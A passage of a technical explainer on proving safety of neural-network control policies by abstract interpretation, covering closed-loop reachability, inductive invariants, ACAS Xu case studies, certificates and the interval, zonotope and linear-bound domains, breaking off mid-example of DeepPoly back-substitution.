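# Proving properties of learned policies by abstract interpretation, and the choice of abstract domain

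## Learned policies and what it means to prove them safe

A policy is a function from observed states to actions. A thermostat's policy, for example, maps a temperature to "heat" or "off". A learned policy comes from training rather than from a designer's rules, most often through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect more reward. Engineers usually store the result as a neural network and sometimes as a decision tree. Researchers often use the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its policy takes the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and returns one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The policy was originally a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe how an array of 45 small networks reproduced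 it in less than 3 megabytes.

Training aims at good results on average, but a proof of safety must cover every state in some set, usually an infinite one. It relies on a mathematical argument about the policy rather than on observing it run. Abstract interpretation, which computes with whole sets of states at once, is one way to build such an argument.

### The network and the loop

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights, adds a list of biases and applies a simple function to every entry. A very common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Layer i of a ReLU network therefore computes

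Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

where Wᵢ holds the weights and Bᵢ the biases. The last layer commonly omits the ReLU. A node is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. Once we know which nodes are active, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, and most verification methods exploit this.

Take a robot that drives straight at a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall in metres, and its policy is a network with two hidden nodes whose output is a speed in metres per second:

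π(d) = ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 3).

Beyond 3 metres, both nodes are active and the speed is 2. Between 1 and 3 metres, only the node for d − 1 is active, so the robot slows down as it approaches. At 1 metre or closer, neither node is active and the robot stands still.

The action then goes to the system under control, called the plant, which produces the next state. The policy and the plant together form the closed loop, s′ = f(s, π(s)), where f describes how the plant responds. If the robot holds each speed for h seconds, its closed loop is d′ = d − h·π(d).

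A safety question needs two more ingredients, a set S₀ of permitted starting states and a set U of unsafe states. Let the robot start anywhere between 2 and 6 metres, and call d ≤ 0 unsafe, since the robot has then hit the wall. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, give the usual recursion for the states that the loop can occupy after each step:

Sᵢ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s ∈ Sᵢ }.

The reachable set is the union of all the Sᵢ. With h = 0.5, the robot's sets are S₁ = [1.5, 5], S₂ = [1.25, 4] and S₃ = [1.125, 3]. The lower end moves halfway to 1 metre at each step but never reaches it. The reachable set is therefore all distances above 1 metre and up to 6 metres, so this robot never touches the wall.

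### One decision or a whole trajectory

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sorts the field by the kind of proof (formal or probabilistic), the strength of the guarantee and temporal scope. Temporal scope matters most here. Step-wise verification checks whether the policy takes a bad action in any state in a given region. It covers a single evaluation of the network and leaves out the plant. Multi-step verification checks whether any trajectory of the closed loop enters an unsafe state.

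Their example is a robot that reads distances from a laser scanner and goes forward, left or right. With an obstacle directly ahead, the step-wise question is whether any scan within a small error of the true one produces "forward". The multi-step question is whether any permitted starting position leads to a collision.

The wall robot shows that a policy can meet a step-wise requirement and still be unsafe. A sensible step-wise requirement is that the robot command zero speed whenever it is within 1 metre of the wall. The formula shows that the network meets this requirement exactly, whatever the value of h. Now suppose the robot holds each speed for two seconds instead of half a second. The network is unchanged and the step-wise proof is still correct, but at 3 metres the robot commands 2 metres per second, which would carry it 4 metres, so it hits the wall. The same happens on the first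 move from every start between 2 and 4 metres.

ACAS Xu is a similar case, in which the properties proved were true and useful but covered only single steps of advice and did not rule out collisions. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead under the conditions they specified. Five years later Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop, assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that only flies straight. They found near mid-air collisions, which they define as a horizontal separation below 500 feet at the same altitude. In one, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow for the turn to help. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's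 path when the advice steers it back in.

Most available tools nevertheless verify step-wise properties. Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification the most mature part of the field, and their comparison of tools and papers includes only three multi-step entries, only one of which offers a formal rather than a probabilistic guarantee. The exact count depends partly on what they selected and how they classified it. They class NNV 2.0 as step-wise, while *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, lists NNV among the closed-loop verifiers. The imbalance itself is in little doubt, since Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues had already observed in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) that most work on verifying networks dealt with single calls, as in image classification.

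### What "safe" can mean over time

The weakest multi-step claim covers a bounded horizon. A policy is safe for n steps if

for every s₀ in S₀ and every t ≤ n, the state s_t lies outside U.

The unsafe set may change with time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attaches a separate set of unsafe states to each step up to a horizon T, which suits a robot that has to avoid a moving obstacle. Safety for all time removes the limit on t, so a proof for 200 steps does not establish it by itself. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, expresses safety for all time with the "always" operator. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain this operator as a requirement on the present moment and every later one.

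Robustness concerns errors in what the policy observes. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if every input within δ of x, measured in each coordinate, receives the same label. They tested one ACAS Xu network at five inputs. Around one input, they found that the advice changes within δ = 0.05 and proved that it does not change within 0.025. Around three others, they proved robustness up to δ = 0.1. Robustness is a weak, step-wise property, since even a policy that always drives forward is perfectly robust. Marzari and colleagues add that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety, because small errors compound over a long run.

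For a closed loop, the more useful requirement is safety despite observation error. The state must stay outside U even if, at every step, the policy receives s + e instead of s, for any error e up to a stated size.

Proofs for all time usually rest on an inductive invariant. This is a set I of states that meets three conditions:

- it contains every starting state, S₀ ⊆ I;
- no step of the closed loop leaves it, so f(s, π(s)) ∈ I for every s ∈ I;
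- it contains no unsafe state, I ∩ U = ∅.

The loop starts inside I and each step keeps it there, so it is never unsafe. For the wall robot with h = 0.5, the interval [1, 6] is such an invariant. It contains the starting interval [2, 6], one step maps it into [1, 5], and it does not reach the wall. Computing S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on would never finish, since each set reaches closer to 1 metre than the last, but checking the invariant takes only one step.

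The same check works when the distance sensor's reading can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres. The robot can then move past the 1-metre mark, but at 0.75 metres the highest possible reading is 1 metre, at which the speed is zero. The interval [0.75, 6] is an invariant for every possible sequence of errors.

Choosing the set is the hard part. The interval [2, 6] contains all the starts and avoids the wall, but it is not invariant, because a robot at 2 metres moves to 1.5. This rules out the interval as a proof of safety but doesn't show that the policy is unsafe. Researchers search for invariants of a prescribed shape. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a polynomial inequality, and a solver looks for coefficients that satisfy the conditions. It proves the invariant for a simpler program that imitates the network rather than for the network itself.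 *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) credits a 2021 method as the first proof technique for neural policies over unbounded time. That method used template polyhedra, which are flat-sided sets whose face directions are fixed in advance.

An invariant also connects the two kinds of verification. The condition that no step leaves I concerns only one step at a time, so a step-wise tool can help to check it if someone has translated the plant's behaviour into a requirement on the network's output. *Vancomycert* describes such a method, called VerSAILLE. An engineer first proves in a theorem prover that a certain range of actions keeps the plant safe forever, then derives a specification for the network from that proof. Any network that meets the specification will also keep the plant safe forever.

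### Why sampled runs are not a proof

Running a policy many times from random starting states can show that it is unsafe, since one failure is enough, but cannot prove it safe. Searching for such a failure is called falsification. Even a long series of successful runs leaves infinitely many starting states untried, and failures can be very rare. König and colleagues found a decision-tree policy with near-maximal reward that failed from 12 of 10⁸ sampled starting states.

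Bak and Tran tested how often random sampling would find collisions in ACAS Xu. They ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number that earlier developers had simulated to evaluate the system, and repeated each experiment a hundred times. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. When the vertical gap closed during the encounter, the average was 0.07. At that rate, if the runs are independent, about 93 batches in 100 would contain no collisions, so an engineer who ran only one batch would probably find no evidence that the system was unsafe. The sampled collisions were also misleading about which speeds are dangerous. In the encounters with a closing vertical gap, no sampled collision involved an own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but analysis of the closed loop found one at 964.

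Sampling can instead support the claim, with some confidence, that the probability of failure is below some figure for a given distribution of starting states. This is useful when the distribution is known and a small risk is tolerable. However, the claim is about typical encounters, and the engineer may be worried about an unusual one.

### Why nobody simply computes the reachable set

Computing the exact reachable set for the wall robot took a few lines of arithmetic because the network had two nodes and the state had one dimension. Each ReLU node is either active or inactive, so n nodes give up to 2ⁿ cases, each with its own linear formula. An ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes, which give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

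Many of those cases never arise, but complexity theory makes it unlikely that any method can always find the relevant ones quickly. The basic question is whether, given linear constraints on a ReLU network's input and output, some permitted input produces a permitted output. Katz and colleagues argued that this problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof and repaired them. Their repair shows that the difficulty lies in finding which nodes are active. Once those are known, what remains is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The problem stays hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU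 nodes has a fixed limit.

These are worst-case results, and solvers often do better in practice. On the ACAS Xu properties, the Reluplex solver of Katz and colleagues always nested far fewer than 300 case distinctions, and the maximum depth, averaged over the networks tested, was 69 or less for every property they report. But Reluplex still took 394,517 seconds, more than four days, to prove one property on 41 networks, and it timed out on another four. The worst-case results and these experiments all concern single decisions.

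The problem gets harder over multiple time steps. A polyhedron is a set with flat faces, and Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) note in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that a ReLU network maps a polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra. With a linear plant, one can therefore compute S₁ exactly as such a union. But the network may split each of these polyhedra into many more at the next step, so their number can multiply with every step.

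No general algorithm can decide reachability when the number of steps is unlimited. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this by building a network that carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can run any program. The plant returns the network's output as the next state, so the closed loop executes the whole program and reaches a certain target state exactly when the program halts. An algorithm for reachability would therefore also decide halting, which is impossible. A network with three inputs and six hidden layers is enough for the proof. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that if the plant is nonlinear, as in ACAS Xu, the problem is undecidable whatever the controller.

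In *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2022) compute the exact one-step reachable set of a linear plant controlled by a two-level lattice network, in time polynomial in the number of neurons. Most trained policies do not have this lattice form.

Because the problem is undecidable, no procedure can answer correctly for every policy, but it may still be possible to prove a given policy safe. The proof doesn't require the exact reachable set. An over-approximation, a larger set that contains every reachable state, is enough if it contains no unsafe state. An analysis is sound if the sets it computes always contain every reachable state. When a sound analysis reports "proved", the property holds for the model under analysis. However, it can raise a false alarm if the over-approximation includes states in U even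 though no real trajectory reaches U.

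## How abstract interpretation proves a property

Abstract interpretation is a general method for computing over-approximations that are sound by construction. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed it in Grenoble in the 1970s to analyse computer programs, which are hard to analyse for the same reason as closed loops, because a program can have infinitely many runs and no algorithm can predict them all. Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, traces the idea to a summer school in 1973, where Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct by inventing invariants for them. Radhia Cousot wanted to calculate the invariants instead, and she started with intervals to keep the calculation feasible.

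Cousot recalls finding errors in program analyses that other researchers had published, including a wrong rule for determining the sign of a result. The Cousots proved their own analysis correct by comparing its results with a formal definition of how a program runs. They published the general framework in 1977, and a second paper in 1979 added the idea of a best over-approximation.

*Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning* (Urban, 2025) illustrates the principle with a bill for items costing €9.95, €35.85, €24.95 and €4.85. Rounding each price up to a number that is easy to add gives €10, €40, €25 and €5, which sum to €80. A customer with €80 can therefore certainly pay. A customer with €78 can also pay, because the true total is €75.60, but can't tell this from the rounded sum.

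### Sets and their descriptions

An exact analysis would work with sets of states, ordered by inclusion. A computer cannot store an arbitrary infinite set, so it works with descriptions of sets. For example, the pair [0, 1] describes all real numbers from 0 to 1. A box extends this to several variables by giving an interval for each.

An abstract domain is a family of descriptions together with the operations that an analysis needs. Each description is called an abstract element, and the set of real states that an element *a* describes is its concretisation, γ(*a*). The distinction matters even for intervals, because the computer handles only *a*, while the property concerns γ(*a*).

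The domain has an order, written a ⊑ b, which the computer can test and which must agree with inclusion: if a ⊑ b, then γ(a) ⊆ γ(b). For intervals the test compares end points. The domain also has a join, a ⊔ b, which is an element that covers both a and b:

γ(a) ∪ γ(b) ⊆ γ(a ⊔ b).

A join can lose precision. For example, the join of [0, 1] and [4, 5] is [0, 5], which includes the gap between 1 and 4, where neither set had any states. In the classical theory, the join is the smallest element that covers both sets. Many domains for neural networks have no smallest such element, and *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) accepts any element that covers both.

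An abstraction function α maps a set X to its description, the smallest element that covers X. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two network nodes that can take only the values (0, 1) and (3, −9). The smallest box around these two points is [0, 3] for the first node and [−9, 1] for the second. The box also contains (1, 0), which never occurs.

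When a smallest element always exists, α and γ form a Galois connection, meaning that α(X) ⊑ a holds exactly when X ⊆ γ(a). Sometimes there is none. For example, no polygon is the smallest one containing a disc, because cutting off a corner always gives a smaller polygon that still contains the disc. Singh and colleagues report that the domains for neural networks typically have this problem, so they require only that α(X) cover X. The soundness proof below does not need α.

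### Sound steps and why they compose

Let F be the exact effect of one operation on a set of states, so that F(X) contains the result for every state in X. An abstract transformer F# is a rule that imitates the operation on abstract elements. It is sound if, for every element a,

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F#(a)).

On the left, the operation acts on every real state that a describes. On the right is the set that the analysis reports, and it must contain all of those results. For intervals, three rules are enough to analyse a ReLU network:

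- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d];
- k·[a, b] = [ka, kb] if k ≥ 0, and [kb, ka] if k < 0;
- ReLU([a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

The ReLU rule is sound because ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the endpoints of the input interval give the smallest and largest outputs.

Sound steps compose. Suppose that a set X₀ passes through n operations with exact effects F₁, …, Fₙ, giving sets Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Xᵢ₋₁). The analysis chooses an element a₀ that covers X₀ and computes aᵢ = Fᵢ#(aᵢ₋₁). Then γ(aᵢ) contains Xᵢ for every i. The proof is by induction. For i = 0 the claim holds by the choice of a₀. If it holds for i − 1, then

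Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Xᵢ₋₁) ⊆ Fᵢ(γ(aᵢ₋₁)) ⊆ γ(Fᵢ#(aᵢ₋₁)) = γ(aᵢ).

The first inclusion holds because adding inputs can only add outputs. The second is the soundness condition for Fᵢ#. If γ(aₙ) lies inside the set of acceptable results, so does Xₙ, which proves the property.

The argument does not depend on what the operations are, so a researcher can prove each rule sound once, on paper, and a program can chain the rules together for any network. The chain a₀, a₁, …, aₙ is itself a proof, because each element is a fact about every possible value at one point in the computation and follows from the previous element by a single rule. Robert Floyd had proposed proving a program correct by attaching an assertion to each point in it, and Cousot notes that the 1977 paper showed this method to be an instance of the framework.

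Analyzing a chain of operations can give an imprecise result even when the rule for each operation is as precise as the domain allows. If a Galois connection exists, the most precise sound rule for an operation F is F#(a) = α(F(γ(a))), which computes the exact result and then takes the smallest abstract element that contains it. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and a program copies x to y, then computes x − y. The best box after the copy is [0, 1] for both variables, and the best interval for the difference over that box is [−1, 1], although the true difference is always 0.

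### A first application to neural networks

The method took four decades to reach neural networks. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) presented what they describe as the first sound and scalable analyser for deep neural networks. Their key idea was to treat safety and robustness as problems in classic abstract interpretation, so they could use the existing theory. They provided abstract transformers for fully connected layers, like those in the previous section, and for the convolutional layers common in image classifiers.

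A trained network is easier to analyse than a program in one way. Singh and colleagues point out that most networks amount to a list of assignments without loops, so one pass through the layers is enough. The difficulty is the large number of nonlinear assignments, one for each ReLU, which the older domains were not designed to handle.

Urban works through a small network that shows how a pass can fail. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and it computes

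p₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 4 and p₂ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 3,

q₁ = 2p₁ + 3p₂ and q₂ = p₁ − p₂,

y₁ = q₁ − q₂ − 14 and y₂ = 0.5q₁ − 1.5q₂ − 8.

A ReLU follows each p and q. The network chooses the first option when y₁ is larger than y₂, and the task is to prove that it chooses this option for all permitted inputs. The interval rules give [4, 6] for p₁ and [3, 4] for p₂, then [17, 24] for q₁ and [0, 3] for q₂. None of these intervals contains a negative number, so the ReLUs change nothing. The output intervals are [0, 10] for y₁ and [−4, 4] for y₂. They overlap, so the analysis cannot rule out that y₂ is larger.

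In fact, y₁ is always larger than y₂, because substituting the formulas gives y₁ − y₂ = 2(x₁ + x₂) + 3, which is at least 3. The interval analysis first loses precision at q₂, where the subtraction rule combines the smallest p₁ with the largest p₂. These values can't occur together, because p₁ and p₂ grow with the same inputs. The rule gives q₂ the range [0, 3], but its true range is [1, 2]. Zonotopes avoid this loss because they record such dependence between variables.

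### Why "proved" is conclusive and "not proved" is not

A sound analysis may add values to the true set but never omits any, so any property it proves holds, but a failed proof may be a false alarm. In Urban's network, for example, the two output intervals overlap only because they include values that no input produces.

Showing that a property is false requires a specific input that violates it, but a value in the computed output set may not come from any input. A verifier can therefore return one of three answers, which Singh and colleagues describe as a proof with a certificate that others can check, a counterexample, or "unknown".

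An engineer can respond to "unknown" with a more precise domain, by dividing the input set into smaller parts, or by searching for a counterexample. Intersecting the results of two sound analyses can also give tighter bounds, and the intersection still contains all the real values because each result does. But safety over unlimited time is undecidable, so any sound analysis that always finishes will sometimes raise a false alarm.

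### From a finite computation to safety for all time

Chaining passes through the network and plant settles only a fixed number of steps, so for safety over all time the analysis has to find an inductive invariant. Let F now stand for one whole step of the closed loop. Every reachable state is either a starting state or the successor of another reachable state, so the reachable set R satisfies

R = S₀ ∪ F(R).

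A solution of such an equation is called a fixpoint, because applying the right-hand side leaves it unchanged. R is the smallest fixpoint. Any post-fixpoint, meaning a set X with S₀ ∪ F(X) ⊆ X, is an inductive invariant and contains R.

The search for one uses the join. Starting from an element a₀ that covers S₀, the analysis computes

aᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ ⊔ F#(aᵢ)

and stops when it reaches a stable element, meaning an element a with F#(a) ⊑ a. Soundness then gives

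F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F#(a)) ⊆ γ(a).

γ(a) contains every starting state, because each join only enlarged the set, and no step of the closed loop leaves it, so it is an inductive invariant. If it also contains no unsafe state, the system never reaches one under this policy, and the analysis has proved this in finitely many iterations.

The elements may keep growing, though, and never become stable. The Cousots solved this with widening, an operation that replaces the join and guarantees that the growth stops. Their original version compares two successive intervals and replaces any bound that is still changing with infinity. Each bound can be replaced only once, so the process must end. Cousot describes widening as a way of capturing mathematical induction, because it produces a general conjecture from the first few cases, which the stability test then checks.

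His example is a program that sets i to 1 and adds 1 while i < m, where m is some large constant. The analysis finds [1, 1], [1, 2] and [1, 3] for i at the start of each round. The upper bound keeps growing, so widening raises it to the largest integer the machine can store. The result is sound but imprecise. One more round tightens it. Only values up to m − 1 pass the test i < m, and the loop body adds 1, so the interval shrinks to [1, m]. The program leaves the loop only when i ≥ m, so i must then equal m. The Cousots called the controlled version of this second phase narrowing.

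Widening can also make the analysis too imprecise to prove the property. For the wall robot from the previous section, with h = 0.5, an analysis that uses the best interval rule for a whole step starts from [2, 6] and finds [1.5, 6], [1.25, 6], [1.125, 6] and so on, without end. Widening the lower bound to minus infinity gives a stable interval, but that interval includes the wall. Further rounds don't shrink it, because a robot at or below 1 metre stays where it is. Another form of widening moves an unstable bound only as far as the next value on a list that the engineer supplies. If the list includes 1, the analysis reaches [1, 6], finds it stable and proves the robot safe.

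The joins themselves can lose precision. Müller and colleagues studied networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until the values settle, and use only the settled values to choose a class. In their example, the standard iteration with joins produced an output interval containing 0, so it could not prove that every input in a small square belongs to the same class. An iteration without joins proved it. The joined element was less precise because it had to cover the intermediate values as well as the settled ones. A safety proof for a closed loop can't ignore intermediate states in this way, because it must show that none of them is unsafe.

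### A complete example

Take a plant whose state is a single number x and whose next state is x′ = x + u, where u is the action. The policy is a network with two hidden nodes:

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x).

Only the first node is active when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative, but u = −0.5x in both cases. The closed loop is therefore x′ = 0.5x, and the state halves at every step. Let the starting set be [−1, 1], and call a state unsafe if it is more than 1.2 from 0. The policy is safe because every trajectory that starts in [−1, 1] stays there.

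Plain interval arithmetic cannot prove it. With x in [−1, 1], −x is also in [−1, 1], so both ReLUs give [0, 1]. Multiplying by the output weights gives [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5], and adding them puts u in [−0.5, 0.5]. The next state is then in

[−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5].

This interval is not inside [−1, 1], so the analysis does not prove that [−1, 1] is an invariant. The interval also includes unsafe states, so the analysis raises a false alarm after one step.

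The interval for u is exact, since u takes every value from −0.5 to 0.5. All of the imprecision comes from the final addition. When x = 1, the action u is −0.5, but the interval for u contains no information about x, so the rule for addition has to allow for x = 1 and u = 0.5 together.

Trying a larger interval does not help. For any p, q ≥ 0, the same calculation takes [−p, q] to [−p − 0.5q, q + 0.5p], which is wider unless p and q are both 0. Repeating the step from [−1, 1] gives [−1.5, 1.5], then [−2.25, 2.25], and after ten steps the bounds are beyond ±57. Widening stops the growth by returning the whole number line, which proves nothing. The interval domain can represent the invariant [−1, 1], but chaining the rules for each operation loses too much precision to verify it. A single best rule for the whole step would map [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] and prove the invariant.

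Splitting the interval at 0 repairs the proof with the same rules. On the right half, x is in [0, 1] and −x is in [−1, 0], so ReLU(x) is in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is exactly 0. The action is in [−0.5, 0], and the next state is in

[0, 1] + [−0.5, 0] = [−0.5, 1].

On the left half, x is in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is exactly 0 and ReLU(−x) is in [0, 1]. The action is in [0, 0.5], and the next state is in

[−1, 0] + [0, 0.5] = [−1, 0.5].

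Every state in [−1, 1] belongs to at least one of the two halves, and both results lie inside [−1, 1], so no step can leave the interval. The interval contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, so the policy is safe for all time.

The split analysis is still imprecise, because the true results are [0, 0.5] and [−0.5, 0]. It proves that the state never leaves [−1, 1] but not that it approaches 0. Splitting each half at its midpoint tightens the bounds slightly. The quarter [0.5, 1], for instance, leads to [0, 0.75], and the four results together lie in [−0.75, 0.75], so the state moves inwards from the edges.

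### The certificate and how to check it

A certificate consists of the abstract elements that a successful analysis leaves behind. For the split analysis it states the proposed invariant, I = [−1, 1], and gives an interval for every quantity on each half:

| Quantity | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| x | [−1, 0] | [0, 1] |
| −x | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] |
| ReLU(x) | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(−x) | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |
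| u | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0] |
| x′ | [−1, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] |

An independent program needs the certificate, the network's weights, the plant equation, the starting and unsafe sets, and the three interval rules. It then runs five checks:

1. The starting set [−1, 1] lies inside I.
2. The two halves together cover I. The left half begins at −1, the right half begins where the left one ends, and the right half ends at 1.
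3. In each column, every interval below the first contains what the interval rules produce from the intervals above it. For u on the right half, the rules give −0.5·[0, 1] + 0.5·[0, 0] = [−0.5, 0], which matches the table. There are ten such checks, five for each half.
4. Both intervals for x′ lie inside I.
5. I contains no state more than 1.2 away from 0.

Checks 2, 3 and 4 show that no step leaves I. Together with the other two checks, they prove safety for all time by the argument already given.

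The checker does not depend on how the analyser found the invariant or why it split the interval at 0. Even if the invariant was a guess or the analyser has bugs, an incorrect certificate would still fail. If the certificate listed [−0.5, −0.25] for u on the right half, the third check would fail because that interval omits the action 0 at x = 0. If the left half ended at −0.1, the second check would find the gap. The third check requires containment rather than equality because an interval that is wider than necessary still gives a valid proof if the later checks succeed.

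The end points in this example are simple fractions, so the checker can calculate with them exactly. Calculations with trained weights usually produce rounding errors, so a program that uses ordinary floating-point numbers must round every lower bound down and every upper bound up to remain sound. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) claim in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* that DeepZ, their analyser for neural networks, is sound under floating-point arithmetic.

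## The main abstract domains and what each costs

An abstract domain for ReLU networks needs a sound rule for the affine part of each layer, which applies the weights and biases, and another for the ReLUs. Most domains in use today compute the affine part exactly and lose precision only at the ReLUs.

Suppose an analysis knows that the input x of a ReLU lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the output y equals x, and if u ≤ 0, the output is 0. Both cases are easy. The difficult nodes are the unstable ones, with l < 0 < u, because the graph of the ReLU bends at 0. The smallest convex set around that graph (a convex set has no dents or holes) is a triangle:

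y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The third side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Most of the ReLU rules below store this triangle or a larger shape around it.

### Boxes

Box analysis uses the interval rules from the previous section. For a neuron y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, they combine into the lower bound

l′ = b + Σ (max(wᵢ, 0)·lᵢ + min(wᵢ, 0)·uᵢ).

The upper bound swaps lᵢ and uᵢ.

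Each rule gives the tightest interval for its own neuron, but, as the earlier examples showed, a box keeps no relation between neurons.

Analysing a network with boxes takes about as much work as running it twice. Many verifiers therefore try boxes first and switch to a slower domain only if boxes fail.

### Octagons and template polyhedra

An octagon adds constraints on pairs of variables, of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. There are about 2n² of them for n variables, and keeping them consistent takes time proportional to n³. Octagons suit ordinary programs because many assignments look like x := y + 3, which an octagon can represent exactly. But a neuron is a weighted sum of many other neurons, and an octagon cannot represent that relation. Singh and colleagues conclude that octagons lose as much precision as boxes on affine layers, require more computation, and have not proved useful for networks.

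Boxes and octagons are both template polyhedra. The engineer fixes a matrix T whose rows are the directions of the faces, and the analysis computes only the vector c in

{x : Tx ≤ c}.

For a box, the rows of T pick out xᵢ and −xᵢ. An octagon adds rows for ±xᵢ ± xⱼ. To carry the set through an affine layer, the analysis solves a linear program for each row t, maximizing t·(Wx + b) subject to Tx ≤ c. For a ReLU layer, it maximizes t·ReLU(x) instead, which adds an on-or-off choice for every unstable node and makes the search exponential in the worst case. Replacing each unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation makes the problem a linear program again but gives a looser bound.

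A template polyhedron loses any relation that does not line up with one of its faces, so someone has to guess in advance which facts the proof will need. The same is true of predicate abstraction, which describes a state by the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. Guessing the right facts is more realistic for the state of a plant, which may have only a few variables with physical meanings, than for a hidden layer with hundreds of neurons.

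### Zonotopes

A zonotope writes every neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols:

xⱼ = cⱼ + gⱼ₁ε₁ + … + gⱼᵣεᵣ, with every εᵢ in [−1, 1].

The range of xⱼ is cⱼ plus or minus the sum of |gⱼᵢ| over i. Two neurons that contain the same symbol vary together, so the zonotope records linear dependence between them.

The affine rule applies the weights to the centres and to the coefficients of each symbol, and it is exact. In Urban's network from the previous section, interval arithmetic gave q₂ = p₁ − p₂ the range [0, 3]. With x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, the zonotope has

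p₁ = 5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and p₂ = 3.5 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂.

Subtracting gives q₂ = 1.5 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂, which has the correct range, [1, 2].

A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it can't represent the triangle around an unstable ReLU. DeepZ, the 2018 analyser mentioned in the previous section, uses a strip between two parallel lines:

y = λx + δ + δ·ε_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and δ = −lu/(2(u − l)).

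The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line is parallel to it and passes through the origin. This zonotope has the smallest area in the x-y plane of any that covers the graph, but its area is still twice the triangle's. It also includes negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces.

Other zonotopes also cover the graph, and none of them is best for every purpose. Singh and colleagues point out that if there were a best ReLU rule, intersecting the results of all the sound rules would give it. But the intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope.

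The strip is good enough for the halving loop from the previous section, x′ = x − 0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), where interval arithmetic could prove the invariant [−1, 1] only after splitting it. A zonotope starts with x = ε₁. Both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, and

ReLU(x) = 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂,

ReLU(−x) = −0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₃.

Substituting gives x′ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.125ε₂ + 0.125ε₃, which lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. This proves the invariant in one pass, without splitting.

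The price is that every unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol, so the description grows as it passes through the network.

Zonotopes have several variants. A CH-zonotope gives each neuron its own extra noise term, which amounts to adding a box to the zonotope. A multi-norm zonotope limits some of the noise terms jointly, for example by bounding the sum of their squares, so it can describe a round set of inputs exactly.

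### Linear bounds for each neuron

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepPoly, which is essentially the same domain as that of CROWN, a 2018 method. Each neuron xᵢ has numeric lower and upper bounds, lᵢ and uᵢ, as well as lower and upper bounds that are linear expressions in earlier neurons.

At an affine layer, both expressions are the weighted sum that defines the neuron, so the rule is exact. The analysis computes the numerical bounds by back-substitution, because putting the previous layer's numerical bounds into the weighted sum would lose the relations between neurons, as interval arithmetic does. To find an upper bound, it replaces each neuron in the sum with that neuron's upper expression if the coefficient is positive and its lower expression if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the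 network's inputs remain.

The DeepPoly paper illustrates this with two inputs in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂, both with range [−2, 2], and the next neuron adds ReLU(x₃) and ReLU(x₄). Interval arithmetic bounds the sum by 2 + 2 = 4. Back-substitution uses the top sides of the two triangles:

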